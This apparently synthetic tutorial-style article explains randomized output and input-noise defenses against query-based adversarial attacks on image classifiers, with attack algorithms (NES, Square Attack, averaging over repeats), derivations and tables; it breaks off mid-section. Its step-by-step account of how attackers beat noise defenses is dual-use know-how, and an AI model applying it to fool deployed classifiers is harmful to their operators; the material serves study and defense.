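# Noisy, reshaped and switching model outputs as a defense against query-based adversarial attacks

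## How query attacks work and what they need from the answers

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and assigns the picture to one class from a fixed list. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute the alteration directly, because the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) gives the direction in which to change the pixels. Many companies, however, keep the network on their own servers and sell access through an interface, where a customer sends a picture, the query, and receives an answer. A query-based attack finds adversarial examples through that interface alone, by sending many nearly identical pictures and comparing the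 answers. One family of defenses makes this comparison unreliable without fixing the classifier's underlying weakness.

### Scores, margin and budgets

The network's raw outputs are its logits, one number $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$ when the input is $x$. The softmax function turns them into scores that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Operators also return the scores because users want to know how much to trust a prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that an attacker needs only these scores.

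Most attackers boil the scores down to one number, the margin loss. If $y$ is the correct class,

$$f(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x),$$

that is, the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. (Some authors put logits in place of scores.) The margin is positive while the classifier is right, and the attack has succeeded once it drops below zero. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class $t$ minimizes $\max_{k \neq t} p_k(x) - p_t(x)$ instead. While the prediction is still correct, the untargeted margin is just the gap between the top two scores, so an interface that hides everything below second place hides nothing this attacker needs.

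The maximum in the formula always selects the rival class that is currently closest, so lowering the margin pushes the picture toward the nearest decision boundary. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that the search loses this guidance and drifts when the attacker switches to cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the correct class's score.

Two budgets limit the attacker. One is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which caps how much the altered picture may differ from the original. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 12.75 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Chen and colleagues use a tighter limit of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Other experiments cap the Euclidean length of the whole change.

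The query budget limits how many queries an attack can make, usually to 10,000 per picture. It is a proxy for the attacker's money and time. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*). At that rate, 10,000 queries cost about $18 and a million cost about $2,400.

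### Estimating the gradient from differences

With the gradient in hand the attacker would repeatedly step downhill on $f$ and clip the result back into the permitted range. Without it, the attacker can measure slopes by trial. Pick a random direction $u$, with an independent standard Gaussian number for every pixel value, move the picture a small distance $\mu$ along it (the attack step), and compare:

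$$g = \frac{f(x + \mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u$$

This is the finite-difference estimator. For small $\mu$ the numerator is close to $\mu\, \nabla f(x) \cdot u$, so $g$ is close to $(\nabla f(x) \cdot u)\, u$, which is the direction $u$ weighted by how steeply the margin changes along it. Averaged over many random directions, this equals the true gradient, since the average of $u u^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. One direction gives very little information about the gradient for an image with a hundred thousand or more pixel values, so the attacker combines several.

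The attack by Ilyas and colleagues, called NES after the natural evolution strategies it borrows from, does this with mirrored pairs. They set the attack step, $\sigma$, to 0.001. One iteration of the attack works as follows.

1. Draw 25 random directions $u$.
2. For each direction send two pictures, $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$. That makes 50 queries.
3. Subtract the second answer of each pair from the first, divide by $2\sigma$, multiply by $u$, and average over the pairs.
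4. Keep only the sign of each entry of this average, and shift every pixel value by 0.01 in the favourable direction.
5. Clip every pixel value to within 0.05 of the original.

The attack uses mirrored pairs because a single answer at $x + \sigma u$ consists almost entirely of the value at $x$, which carries no information about direction. Subtracting the two answers in a pair removes that value. Step 4 also makes the attack tolerate errors in the estimate, so the image still moves downhill overall even if the estimate's length is badly off and its sign is wrong for many pixels.

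Ilyas and colleagues tested a harder task than causing any misclassification. For each of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, they picked a random target class and raised its probability rather than lowering the margin. They succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. Measuring each pixel's slope separately would have taken 536,406 queries for a single gradient. The attack needs far fewer queries when there is no target class. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) recorded no failures for NES against an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with an average of about 1,030 queries.

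The division in step 3 lets a little noise do a lot of damage to the attack. An attack step of 0.001 moves a typical pixel value by a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the two answers in a pair are nearly equal. The attacker then divides their difference by 0.002, which multiplies both the difference and any error in it by 500.

### Searching with the sign alone

In a random search attack, the attacker proposes a change to the input and keeps it only if the margin falls. This requires only the sign of $f(x + \mu u) - f(x)$, not the slope. The best-known attack of this type is Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which is now part of AutoAttack, a widely used suite for testing robustness.

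The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, so that almost every pixel value sits at one of the two extremes the budget allows. In each step the attacker picks a square at a random position, draws $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ for each colour channel, adds it throughout the square and clips the result to the allowed range. Each pixel value in the square either flips to its opposite extreme or stays the same. The attacker then queries the model with the new picture and computes its margin. If this margin is the lowest so far, the attacker keeps the new picture and records its margin; otherwise the attacker discards the square. The attacker never queries the current picture again, and compares each new margin only with the recorded one.

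The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each square covers 5% of the picture at first, or 50 by 50 pixels if the picture is 224 pixels wide. The area then halves eight times over 10,000 steps, down to 3 by 3 pixels. The differences between answers therefore start large and become small as the attack proceeds.

Squares suit these networks because convolutional filters, the networks' first processing stage, themselves work on small square patches. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average cost on a ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 339. With squares the attack failed on none of the ResNet-50 pictures, and half of its successes needed 11 queries or fewer. On another ImageNet network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so for at least half the pictures the opening stripes were already enough. (These averages and medians count successful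 attacks only.)

Flattening the gradients that an attacker follows is unlikely to stop query attacks, as Square Attack shows. On a handwritten-digit classifier with misleading gradients, a gradient attack with full access to the network and 100 restarts left 36.0% of the images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 2.4% using only queries. Passing the margin through a fixed increasing function that keeps zero at zero would not help either, because every comparison the attack makes would come out the same.

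Undefended classifiers have almost no resistance to either method. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports attack success rates against an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, meaning the share of attacked pictures on which the attacker causes an error within both budgets. NES succeeded on 99.48% of pictures with an average of 347 queries, and Square Attack succeeded on 100% with an average of 115.

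### One decision, worked through

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the picture shows a cat. The attacker queries the classifier with the current picture, changes one small square, and queries again.

| Class | Logit before | Score before | Logit after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 2.0 | 0.574 | 1.9 | 0.529 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0.348 | 1.6 | 0.392 |
| Fox | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0.0 | 0.079 |

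The classifier answers "cat" both times, but the margin fell by 0.089, from 0.574 − 0.348 = 0.226 to 0.529 − 0.392 = 0.137. The random-search attacker therefore keeps the square and next needs a margin below 0.137. An attacker using the finite-difference estimator would also use the size of the drop, giving the direction $u$ the weight −0.089/μ. A downhill step subtracts the estimate, so it would move the picture further along $u$.

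If the second answer had come back with a margin 0.1 too high, at 0.237, the attacker would have discarded a good square. One mistake barely slows the attack, since the attacker makes hundreds of these decisions and can find an equally good square later. The defender has to spoil a large share of the decisions to stop the attack, and the error needed to spoil each one depends on how far the true margin moved.

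### The assumption, and three ways to break it

Both kinds of attacker assume that two answers differ only because the two inputs differ, so a lower returned margin means the picture is closer to being misclassified. Qin and colleagues describe the core of every query attack as a search for a direction, which relies on exact feedback from consecutive queries. The assumption was so natural that *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) had to recommend in its conclusion that attackers start accounting for the target's randomness.

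A defender can disrupt a query attack by adding fresh random noise to the input, the network's internal features or the scores at every query, so that the same picture sent twice gets two different answers.

Altered scores mislead the attacker about how a change to the picture affects the margin. The operator computes the true margin but returns a different one, for instance one that rises over short stretches where the true margin falls. This works even if the alteration is entirely deterministic, so that answers differ only because the inputs do. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) contrasts this with input noise. Disturbing the input returns $f(D(x))$, the true margin of a different picture, while altering the output returns $D(f(x))$, a different margin for the same picture. Only altering the output can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

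The third way is to switch between models. If one network answers the first query and another answers the second, the difference between the answers reflects both the attacker's change and the disagreement between the two networks.

These defenses do not remove the adversarial examples, which remain within 0.05 of the original picture. Chen and colleagues say that their own defense does not improve worst-case robustness, meaning resistance to an attacker with full access to the network. The defenses make adversarial examples harder to find, and how much that helps depends on what the attacker is allowed to do.

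### What the attacker has

In the usual threat model, the attacker can query the model but has no access to its weights, gradients or training data, and has no substitute model. The attacker knows the correct class of the picture and may send any input, including the same one many times. Dashtbani and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which defense is running and how it works, but not its random draws. This is the sensible assumption for judging a defense, because the operator cannot count on keeping the design secret.

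Attackers using score-based methods such as NES and Square Attack can measure progress from the returned scores long before the prediction changes. Label-only attackers see only the predicted class, which was the same both times in the cat example, so they need more queries. Chen and colleagues put the number at thousands, compared with dozens for score-based attackers.

The exclusion of substitute models is more debatable. An attacker with a similar network can craft adversarial examples on it and send the target only the finished image, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Qin and colleagues leave this attacker out because, they argue, a good substitute usually requires the target's own training set, which is hard to obtain. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) adds that training a substitute takes a lot of computation. Transfer is also unreliable when the attacker wants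 a particular wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of such examples transferred.

These are reasons to expect fewer attackers of this sort, but they do not make the attack impossible. Earlier researchers fooled commercial classifiers from Google and Amazon by training substitute models on synthetic inputs that the target had labelled. An attacker who arrives with a finished adversarial image does not need to compare the target's answers, so an operator worried about that attacker needs a different kind of defense.

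## Adding noise to the input, the features or the scores

The simplest way to make an attacker's comparisons unreliable is to add random noise, and most versions of this defense need no retraining. The operator must choose where to add the noise and how much. More noise disrupts more of the attacker's comparisons but also degrades more of the answers ordinary customers receive.

### Noise on the picture

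Small Noise Defense, from *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, takes one line of code. Each time a picture $x$ arrives, the operator adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $\nu$ to every pixel value, so that the network computes

$$f(x + \nu v), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

with a new $v$ for every query. Random Noise Defense (RND), which Qin and colleagues published in the same year, is the same operation. The two papers differ in their analysis and in how strong an attacker they test. A common setting is $\nu = 0.01$, which shifts a typical pixel value by two or three steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

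*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* uses a one-dimensional example to show why even small noise matters. An attacker queries a function at 1.000 and 1.001 to estimate its slope. The defender adds random noise of 0.08 to the first query and −0.03 to the second, so the attacker receives the function's values at 1.080 and 0.971. These points are about a hundred times further apart than the attacker believes, and in the opposite order.

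The same paper measured the effect on CIFAR-10 pictures. With $\nu = 0.01$, a picture's margin varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.04, averaged over 1,000 pictures. If the margin is roughly linear over such short distances, an attack step of 0.001 changes it by about 0.004, a tenth of that standard deviation.

Earlier defenses also added noise to classifiers, but in much larger amounts. Random Self-Ensemble, from 2017, adds noise of 0.2 to the image and 0.1 inside the network, which lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 91.3% to 83.4%. With Small Noise Defense at $\nu = 0.01$, the same network's accuracy was 90.6%. On ImageNet, the same setting lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5% and cut the average success rate of six attacks, three of them label-only, from 87.9% to 10.0% with 20,000 queries each. Even $\nu = 0.001$, which had no measurable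 effect on accuracy, cut the average to 29.5%.

Randomized smoothing is a separate, better-known use of Gaussian noise. The operator classifies many noisy copies of each picture and returns the majority class, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer. The noise is usually 0.25 or more. Qin and colleagues point out that the majority vote multiplies the computation and gives a query attacker a less noisy answer. Their defense runs the network on a single noisy copy per query.

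### How often a comparison comes out wrong

The effect of a given amount of noise depends on the size of the attack step, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose the margin is linear near $x$, with gradient $g$, and the attacker tries a Gaussian direction $u$. Without a defense the margin changes by $\mu\, g \cdot u$. With fresh noise on both queries the attacker instead observes

$$\mu\, g \cdot u + \nu\, g \cdot (v_1 - v_2).$$

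Each of $g \cdot u$, $g \cdot v_1$ and $g \cdot v_2$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\lVert g \rVert$. The true change is therefore $\lVert g \rVert \mu a$, and the observed change is $\lVert g \rVert (\mu a + \sqrt{2}\,\nu b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians.

Now picture $(a, b)$ as a point on a plane. It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The observed change has the wrong sign exactly when the point falls between the line $a = 0$ and the line $\mu a + \sqrt{2}\,\nu b = 0$. These lines enclose two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu)$, and dividing the two angles by the full circle gives

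$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

This is a rough approximation, not a published theorem. It ignores the curvature of the margin, and it does not describe Square Attack well. The squares are not Gaussian, and if noise once makes the recorded margin too low, the attacker keeps rejecting good squares until another candidate beats that record.

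| Defense noise ÷ attack step (ν/μ) | Comparisons with the wrong sign | Extra directions needed by a gradient estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.02 times as many |
| 1 | 30% | 3 times |
| 10 | 48% | 201 times |
| 20 | 49% | 801 times |

(The last column comes from a second calculation, explained below.) The probability doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, that is, on how steep the margin is at the current picture. It also never exceeds 50%, so noise can at most reduce an attacker to guessing.

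Qin and colleagues found that NES, on CIFAR-10 with $\nu = \mu = 0.01$, failed on almost no images even though it got 30% of its comparisons wrong. They conclude that earlier work, including Small Noise Defense, overestimated how well small noise protects a model because it did not consider attackers who choose a larger step.

Part of the explanation is that the mistakes fall mostly on directions in which the true change is small, and these matter little. At $\nu = \mu$, an attacker misreads 47% of the directions in which the true change is a tenth of its standard deviation, but only 8% of those in which it is twice the standard deviation. NES also averages over its directions instead of deciding on each one separately. The defender's noise is independent of the direction $u$, so the errors it causes point in random directions and largely cancel, while the true slopes add up.

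The same approximation tells how much this averaging costs the attacker. An estimate from $n$ directions in a picture with $d$ pixel values has, on average, the true gradient as one component. At right angles to it stands an error with a squared length of about

$$\lVert g \rVert^2\, \frac{d}{n} \left(1 + 2\,\frac{\nu^2}{\mu^2}\right).$$

The first term in the bracket is large even without a defense. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so with 25 directions the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.09. NES still succeeds because it takes many steps that are each slightly better than random. Noise at $\nu = \mu$ lowers the cosine to about 0.05, but the attacker can restore it by using three times as many directions. This is feasible with a budget of 10,000 queries, since NES needs only a few hundred to defeat undefended CIFAR-10 networks. At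 $\nu = 20\mu$ the attacker would need 801 times as many directions, which exceeds that budget.

Querying in mirrored pairs, one query on each side of the picture, helps the attacker further because it doubles the signal. About 20% of the signs are then wrong at $\nu = \mu$, and the attacker needs only 1.5 times as many directions.

### What the theorems prove

Qin and colleagues support RND with formal results that assume the margin is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that it never changes by more than a constant $L$ times the distance moved. Their Theorem 1 bounds the average squared gradient of the smoothed loss along the path of an attacker who uses the finite-difference estimator. This average measures how far the attacker still is from a point where no downhill direction remains. The bound shrinks as the attacker takes more steps and grows in proportion to $\nu/\mu + 0.71$. The corresponding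 bound on the number of queries grows with the square of that sum. At $\nu = 20\mu$, it is about 860 times its noiseless value, close to the factor of 801 above.

Theorem 3 deals with random search. The probability that noise reverses the sign of a comparison is at most

$$\frac{2 L \nu \sqrt{d}}{|f(x + \mu u) - f(x)|}.$$

The upper limit on the attacker's mistakes rises with the defender's noise and falls as the true change grows. Taking larger steps increases the true change.

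Fu and colleagues, who proposed Dashed Line Defense, object that both results give upper bounds on the attacker's error, whereas a proof of protection would need a lower bound. An upper bound guarantees that the attacker's error stays within a certain limit, and raising that limit allows more error without causing any. A lower bound would show that the attacker makes at least a certain number of mistakes or needs at least a certain number of queries. Fu and colleagues also consider the smoothness assumptions too restrictive for real networks.

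The objection is correct, and Theorem 3 guarantees little. Qin and colleagues approximate the true change as $L \mu \lVert u \rVert$, and the length of a Gaussian direction is close to $\sqrt{d}$. With these values the bound becomes $2\nu/\mu$, which exceeds 100% once the noise is more than half the attack step. A defender would want to use noise above that level, where the bound is uninformative. The arctangent formula gives an estimate instead of an upper bound, but it is only as good as its assumption of a linear margin, so the case for noise depends on experiments.

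### Noise on the hidden features

An operator with access to the inside of the network can add noise to a layer's output, called its features. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) do this at one or more chosen layers, adding fresh Gaussian noise each time a picture passes through and before the next layer receives the features.

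To see what this changes, write $h(x)$ for the features at the noisy layer and let $\nu$ stand for the noise added to them. The derivation above goes through as before, except that the defender's noise now acts through the slope of the margin with respect to the features, while the attacker's step still acts through the slope with respect to the pixels:

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\nu}{\mu} \cdot \frac{\lVert \nabla_{h} f \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{x} f \rVert}\right).$$

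A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues contains the same arctangent, but with a square root that this formula lacks, because their $\nu$ and $\mu$ are variances. They claim only that the probability of a wrong decision rises with their expression, not that the two are equal.

With input noise, the ratio of the two slopes is 1, so it drops out. With feature noise, the defender can exploit the ratio by choosing a layer where it is high. When Nguyen and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 pictures one gradient step toward misclassification, the ratio also rose at the layers they examined, so the noise disturbs the attacker more as the attack proceeds.

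A high ratio doesn't help if the noise also ruins accuracy. Noise changes the predicted class when it pushes the margin below zero, which is likely for pictures whose margin is small compared with the slope at the noisy layer. A good layer for adding noise is therefore one where pictures with steep slopes also have wide margins. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much disturbance noise at each layer of VGG-19, an older convolutional network, produces for a one-point loss of accuracy. Deeper layers did better than the input, but the first few layers did not.

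They then tuned both defenses to lose about the same clean accuracy and ran attacks with 10,000 queries. The difference was clearest for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, where both versions had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, but Square Attack left 27.1% of the pictures correctly classified with input noise and 58.4% with feature noise. The gap was small on other networks. On ImageNet, with a loss of roughly two points in clean accuracy, a ResNet-50 still classified 39.8% correctly under attack with input noise and 41.5% with feature noise, and the transformer DeiT 66.0% and 69.0%. Against NES, input noise was slightly ahead on three of the four ImageNet networks.

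The slope alone does not identify the best layer either, so an operator would have to test several. When Nguyen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to a single layer of VGG-19 at a time, layer 15 had a steeper slope than layer 1, but the model classified fewer pictures correctly under Square Attack with the noise at layer 15 (50.6%) than at layer 1 (56.7%).

Dashtbani and colleagues compared both defenses with their own method and found that feature noise reduced accuracy less than input noise but was not consistently the stronger defense. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, feature noise that lowered accuracy by 0.2 points reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 77.5%. Input noise had to lower accuracy by 2.1 points to reduce the success rate to 75.5%. Bandit, a refinement of NES that reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, succeeded on 67.5% of the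 pictures with feature noise and on 53.3% with the same input noise.

### Noise on the scores

Adding noise to the scores requires access only to the network's outputs. Khan, Khan and Park proposed the idea in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), and Park, Khan and colleagues developed it further in *Output Randomization* (2021). The operator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each score before returning it. The returned scores may not add up to one, and a small score can become negative.

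Each comparison of two margins involves four noisy scores, so its noise has a standard deviation of $2s$. By the same approximation as before, the attacker gets the sign wrong with probability $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(2s / (\mu \lVert g \rVert)\right)$. Score noise therefore hides the attacker's progress best where the margin is nearly flat, and less as the margin gets steeper. Input noise does not have this weakness, because a steep margin amplifies the defender's noise and the attacker's step equally.

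In return, the operator can calculate the cost in accuracy directly. If the top score leads another class by $\delta$, that class overtakes it with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\, s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian number. Adding this up over all the rival classes gives an upper limit on the chance that noise changes the prediction. The operator can then fix a tolerable error rate and solve for $s$.

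The formula printed in Park and colleagues' paper mistakenly divides $\delta$ by the variance $2s^2$ instead of the standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. In the earlier example, where "cat" leads "dog" by 0.226, the correct formula gives a maximum $s$ of 0.069 for a 1% chance of error. The printed formula gives 0.22, which would let "dog" overtake "cat" in about 23% of queries.

Park and colleagues tested score noise on 100 ImageNet pictures. With $s = 0.01$ they saw no loss of accuracy, but the success rate fell only from 100% to 73% for NES and from 92% to 58% for Bandit. With $s = 0.1$ the two attacks succeeded on only 2% and 7% of the pictures, but that much noise would make the model label the cat a dog in about one query in 18. The experiment also favoured the defender, because Park and colleagues kept the attack step at 0.0001, a tenth of the usual step for NES. When they let an attacker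 average repeated answers and use a different optimizer, the attack on their CIFAR-10 network succeeded.

### Training the network to tolerate more noise

Since the attacker chooses $\mu$, the defender wants $\nu$ to be as large as possible without losing too much accuracy. At $\nu = 0.02$, Small Noise Defense already reduced the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network from 91.3% to 87.6%. Qin and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on pictures with Gaussian noise added, so that it learns to classify noisy pictures. They call this Gaussian augmentation fine-tuning (GF), and its combination with input noise RND-GF. The operator needs the network's weights and suitable training data for the fine-tuning, whereas input noise alone takes one line of code.

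Qin and colleagues also included adversarial training in their comparison, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. They used $\nu = 0.02$ for the ordinary network and $\nu = 0.05$ for the fine-tuned and adversarially trained ones. Each attacker could change a pixel value by up to 0.05 and send up to 10,000 queries. For every attack, they searched for the best step size and tried averaging over 1, 5 or 10 repeated queries, so these results are for attackers who adapt to the noise. SignHunter, in the fourth column of numbers, is a random-search attack that flips the sign of parts of the perturbation.

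The tables give the share of pictures on which the attack failed, with the average number of queries for a successful attack in brackets.

| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.6% | 1.0% (466) | 3.0% (210) | 3.0% (168) | 2.0% (137) |
| Fine-tuning only | 91.7% | 40.7% (999) | 11.6% (745) | 2.7% (348) | 6.1% (581) |
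| RND | 93.6% | 5.0% (843) | 47.8% (273) | 22.6% (977) | 11.6% (762) |
| RND-GF | 92.4% | 51.6% (2,806) | 84.1% (1,224) | 40.7% (1,017) | 37.8% (1,207) |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% (822) | 62.3% (1,452) | 47.6% (766) | 49.9% (1,135) |
| Adversarial training + RND | 87.4% | 84.2% (2,499) | 89.1% (892) | 73.7% (768) | 73.0% (1,170) |

| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
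|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74.9% | 0% (1,032) | 2.0% (329) | 3.0% (264) | 0% (77) |
| Fine-tuning only | 74.7% | 3.0% (1,686) | 2.0% (601) | 0% (329) | 0% (97) |
| RND | 73.0% | 24.5% (3,042) | 53.6% (391) | 31.4% (661) | 10.1% (82) |
| RND-GF | 71.2% | 42.1% (2,489) | 60.3% (496) | 34.8% (514) | 14.6% (1,010) |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% (2,113) | 41.6% (1,092) | 28.9% (1,523) | 15.9% (1,109) |
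| Adversarial training + RND | 58.2% | 86.4% (2,557) | 81.0% (448) | 63.2% (724) | 38.6% (1,306) |

Noise alone gives modest protection against a well-tuned attacker. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 3 points, and NES still succeeded on 95% of the pictures and Square Attack on 88%. On ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on about 90% of the pictures with an average of 82 queries, barely more than the 77 without a defense. This is probably because the large squares at the start of the attack change the margin by much more than the noise does, so the attack succeeds on the easy pictures before the noise begins to matter.

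Fine-tuning raised every failure rate, but unevenly. On CIFAR-10, the failure rate of Square Attack rose from 11.6% to 37.8%, while accuracy fell by another 1.2 points. The failure rate of NES rose from 5.0% to 51.6%, but much of this increase may come from fine-tuning alone, since the fine-tuned network stopped NES on 40.7% of the pictures without any noise. On ImageNet, where fine-tuning alone stopped almost no attacks, RND-GF gained only 4.5 points against Square Attack and lost nearly 2 points of accuracy.

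Noise was most useful when combined with adversarial training. The combination has the highest attack failure rate in every column of both tables. On ImageNet, adding noise to the adversarially trained network raised the failure rate of Square Attack by 22.7 points, whereas adding it to the ordinary network raised it by 10.1. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern with feature noise on a small CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 queries of Square Attack, the network still classified 32.5% of the pictures correctly with adversarial training, 37.6% with feature noise and 77.8% with both. A plausible explanation is that an attacker needs many more good decisions to fool an adversarially trained network within the same perturbation budget, so noise has more chances to cause a wrong one. Such networks also tolerate more noise. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy, on ImageNet by more than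 13 points before any noise is added.

Combining noise with adversarial training also helps against attackers who use a substitute network. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* reports that noise alone could not effectively stop Subspace Attack, which takes its candidate directions from the gradients of substitute networks and refines them with queries. Together with adversarial training, noise of 0.01 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4% with 20,000 queries.

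The measured protection from input noise varies widely between studies. Against Square Attack on ImageNet with $\nu = 0.02$, the share of images that survived on a ResNet-50 was 10.1% for Qin and colleagues and 24.5% for Dashtbani and colleagues. Fu and colleagues measured 53.3% on a related network, WideResNet-50, but their attacker used the standard attack with only 2,500 queries, while Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and used the best settings they could find. The result also depends on the definition of success. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the margin is below zero, which can happen by chance on a single query to a noisy network. Nguyen and colleagues require the network's average answer to be wrong, and they measured 39.8% on a ResNet-50 with input noise tuned to lower accuracy by about two points.

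## How averaging and larger steps recover the signal

Gaussian noise is as likely to raise a model's output as to lower it, so an attacker who knows about the noise can remove most of its effect by sending each picture several times and averaging the outputs. The attacker can also take a larger step, which makes the true change in the margin larger relative to the noise. A larger step requires no extra queries, so a defense that withstands ten repeats may still fail against a better choice of step.

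### Where the averaging attack comes from

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues invented the method, which they called expectation over transformation (EOT), for a different problem. Adversarial pictures tended to stop working once the angle or viewpoint changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) they therefore optimized the altered picture $x'$ for its average effect over a whole distribution $T$ of transformations:

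$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants, subject to a limit on how different the transformed pictures may look. They estimated the gradient of this average by drawing new transformations at each step and computing the gradient through them.

A randomized defense is also a distribution of transformations, but the operator samples them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this fact in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of nine defenses from a single conference. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the useful gradient from the attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three types of obfuscated gradients. Averaging defeats one of them, stochastic gradients, which arise when the network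 is random or the operator transforms the input at random.

The pattern continued after the 2018 study. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that defenses that inject noise into a network still often get most of their measured robustness from obfuscation. They also show that obfuscation can occur without its five typical symptoms, so the absence of those symptoms does not prove that a defense is sound, as many researchers had begun to assume.

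These attackers had full access to the network, and each random draw gave them a complete gradient. A query attacker gets one margin per query and has to average those instead. Write $\bar f_M(x)$ for the mean of $M$ answers to the same picture $x$, each with fresh noise from the defender. The finite-difference estimator then becomes

$$\tilde g = \frac{\bar f_M(x + \mu u) - \bar f_M(x)}{\mu}\, u,$$

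with the same direction $u$ in all $2M$ queries.

### Repeats compared with step size

Averaging $M$ answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{M}$. In the linear approximation used earlier for single queries, the probability that a comparison has the wrong sign becomes

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}{\mu \sqrt{M}}\right).$$

Repeats and step size matter only through the product $\mu\sqrt{M}$, so making the step $k$ times larger has the same effect as using $k^2$ times as many repeats. The table shows this for $\nu = 0.02$ and a typical NES step of 0.001.

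| Repeats at μ = 0.001 | Step with the same effect and no repeats | Comparisons with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 30% |
| 2,500 | 0.05 | 16% |

Ten repeats barely help at this noise level. A hundred would help, but would use up a budget of 10,000 queries in 50 comparisons. Making the step ten times larger gives the same improvement as a hundred repeats, without extra queries.

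For an attacker who estimates gradients, repeats have another drawback. The squared error of the estimate, from the same approximation, is about

$$\lVert g \rVert^2\, \frac{d}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2 M}\right)$$

with $n$ directions and $M$ repeats of each. Suppose the attacker can afford $B = nM$ comparisons for one estimate. Substituting $n = B/M$ gives

$$\lVert g \rVert^2\, \frac{d}{B}\left(M + \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

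which is smallest at $M = 1$. A new direction averages out the defender's noise just as well as a repeat does, and it also explores. When the noise is twenty times the step, the difference is negligible (810 against 801 in the bracket for ten repeats). When they are equal, ten repeats make the squared error four times as large as ten new directions would. So NES already contains an averaging attack, and a designer who tests NES with more repeats but the same small step has hardly strengthened it.

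### What limits the step

The attacker cannot keep enlarging the step, because the margin is roughly linear only near the picture. Over a longer distance, the attacker measures the average slope of a curved function, which may differ from the slope at the current picture. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* raises this objection to larger steps. On an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian step of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of about 3.9, while experiments with a Euclidean limit usually allow a total change of 5. A step of $\mu = 0.05$ has a length of about 19.

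Qin and colleagues tabulated failure rates for several step sizes in their paper's supplement. ZOsignSGD is closely related to NES. The ImageNet network is Inception v3.

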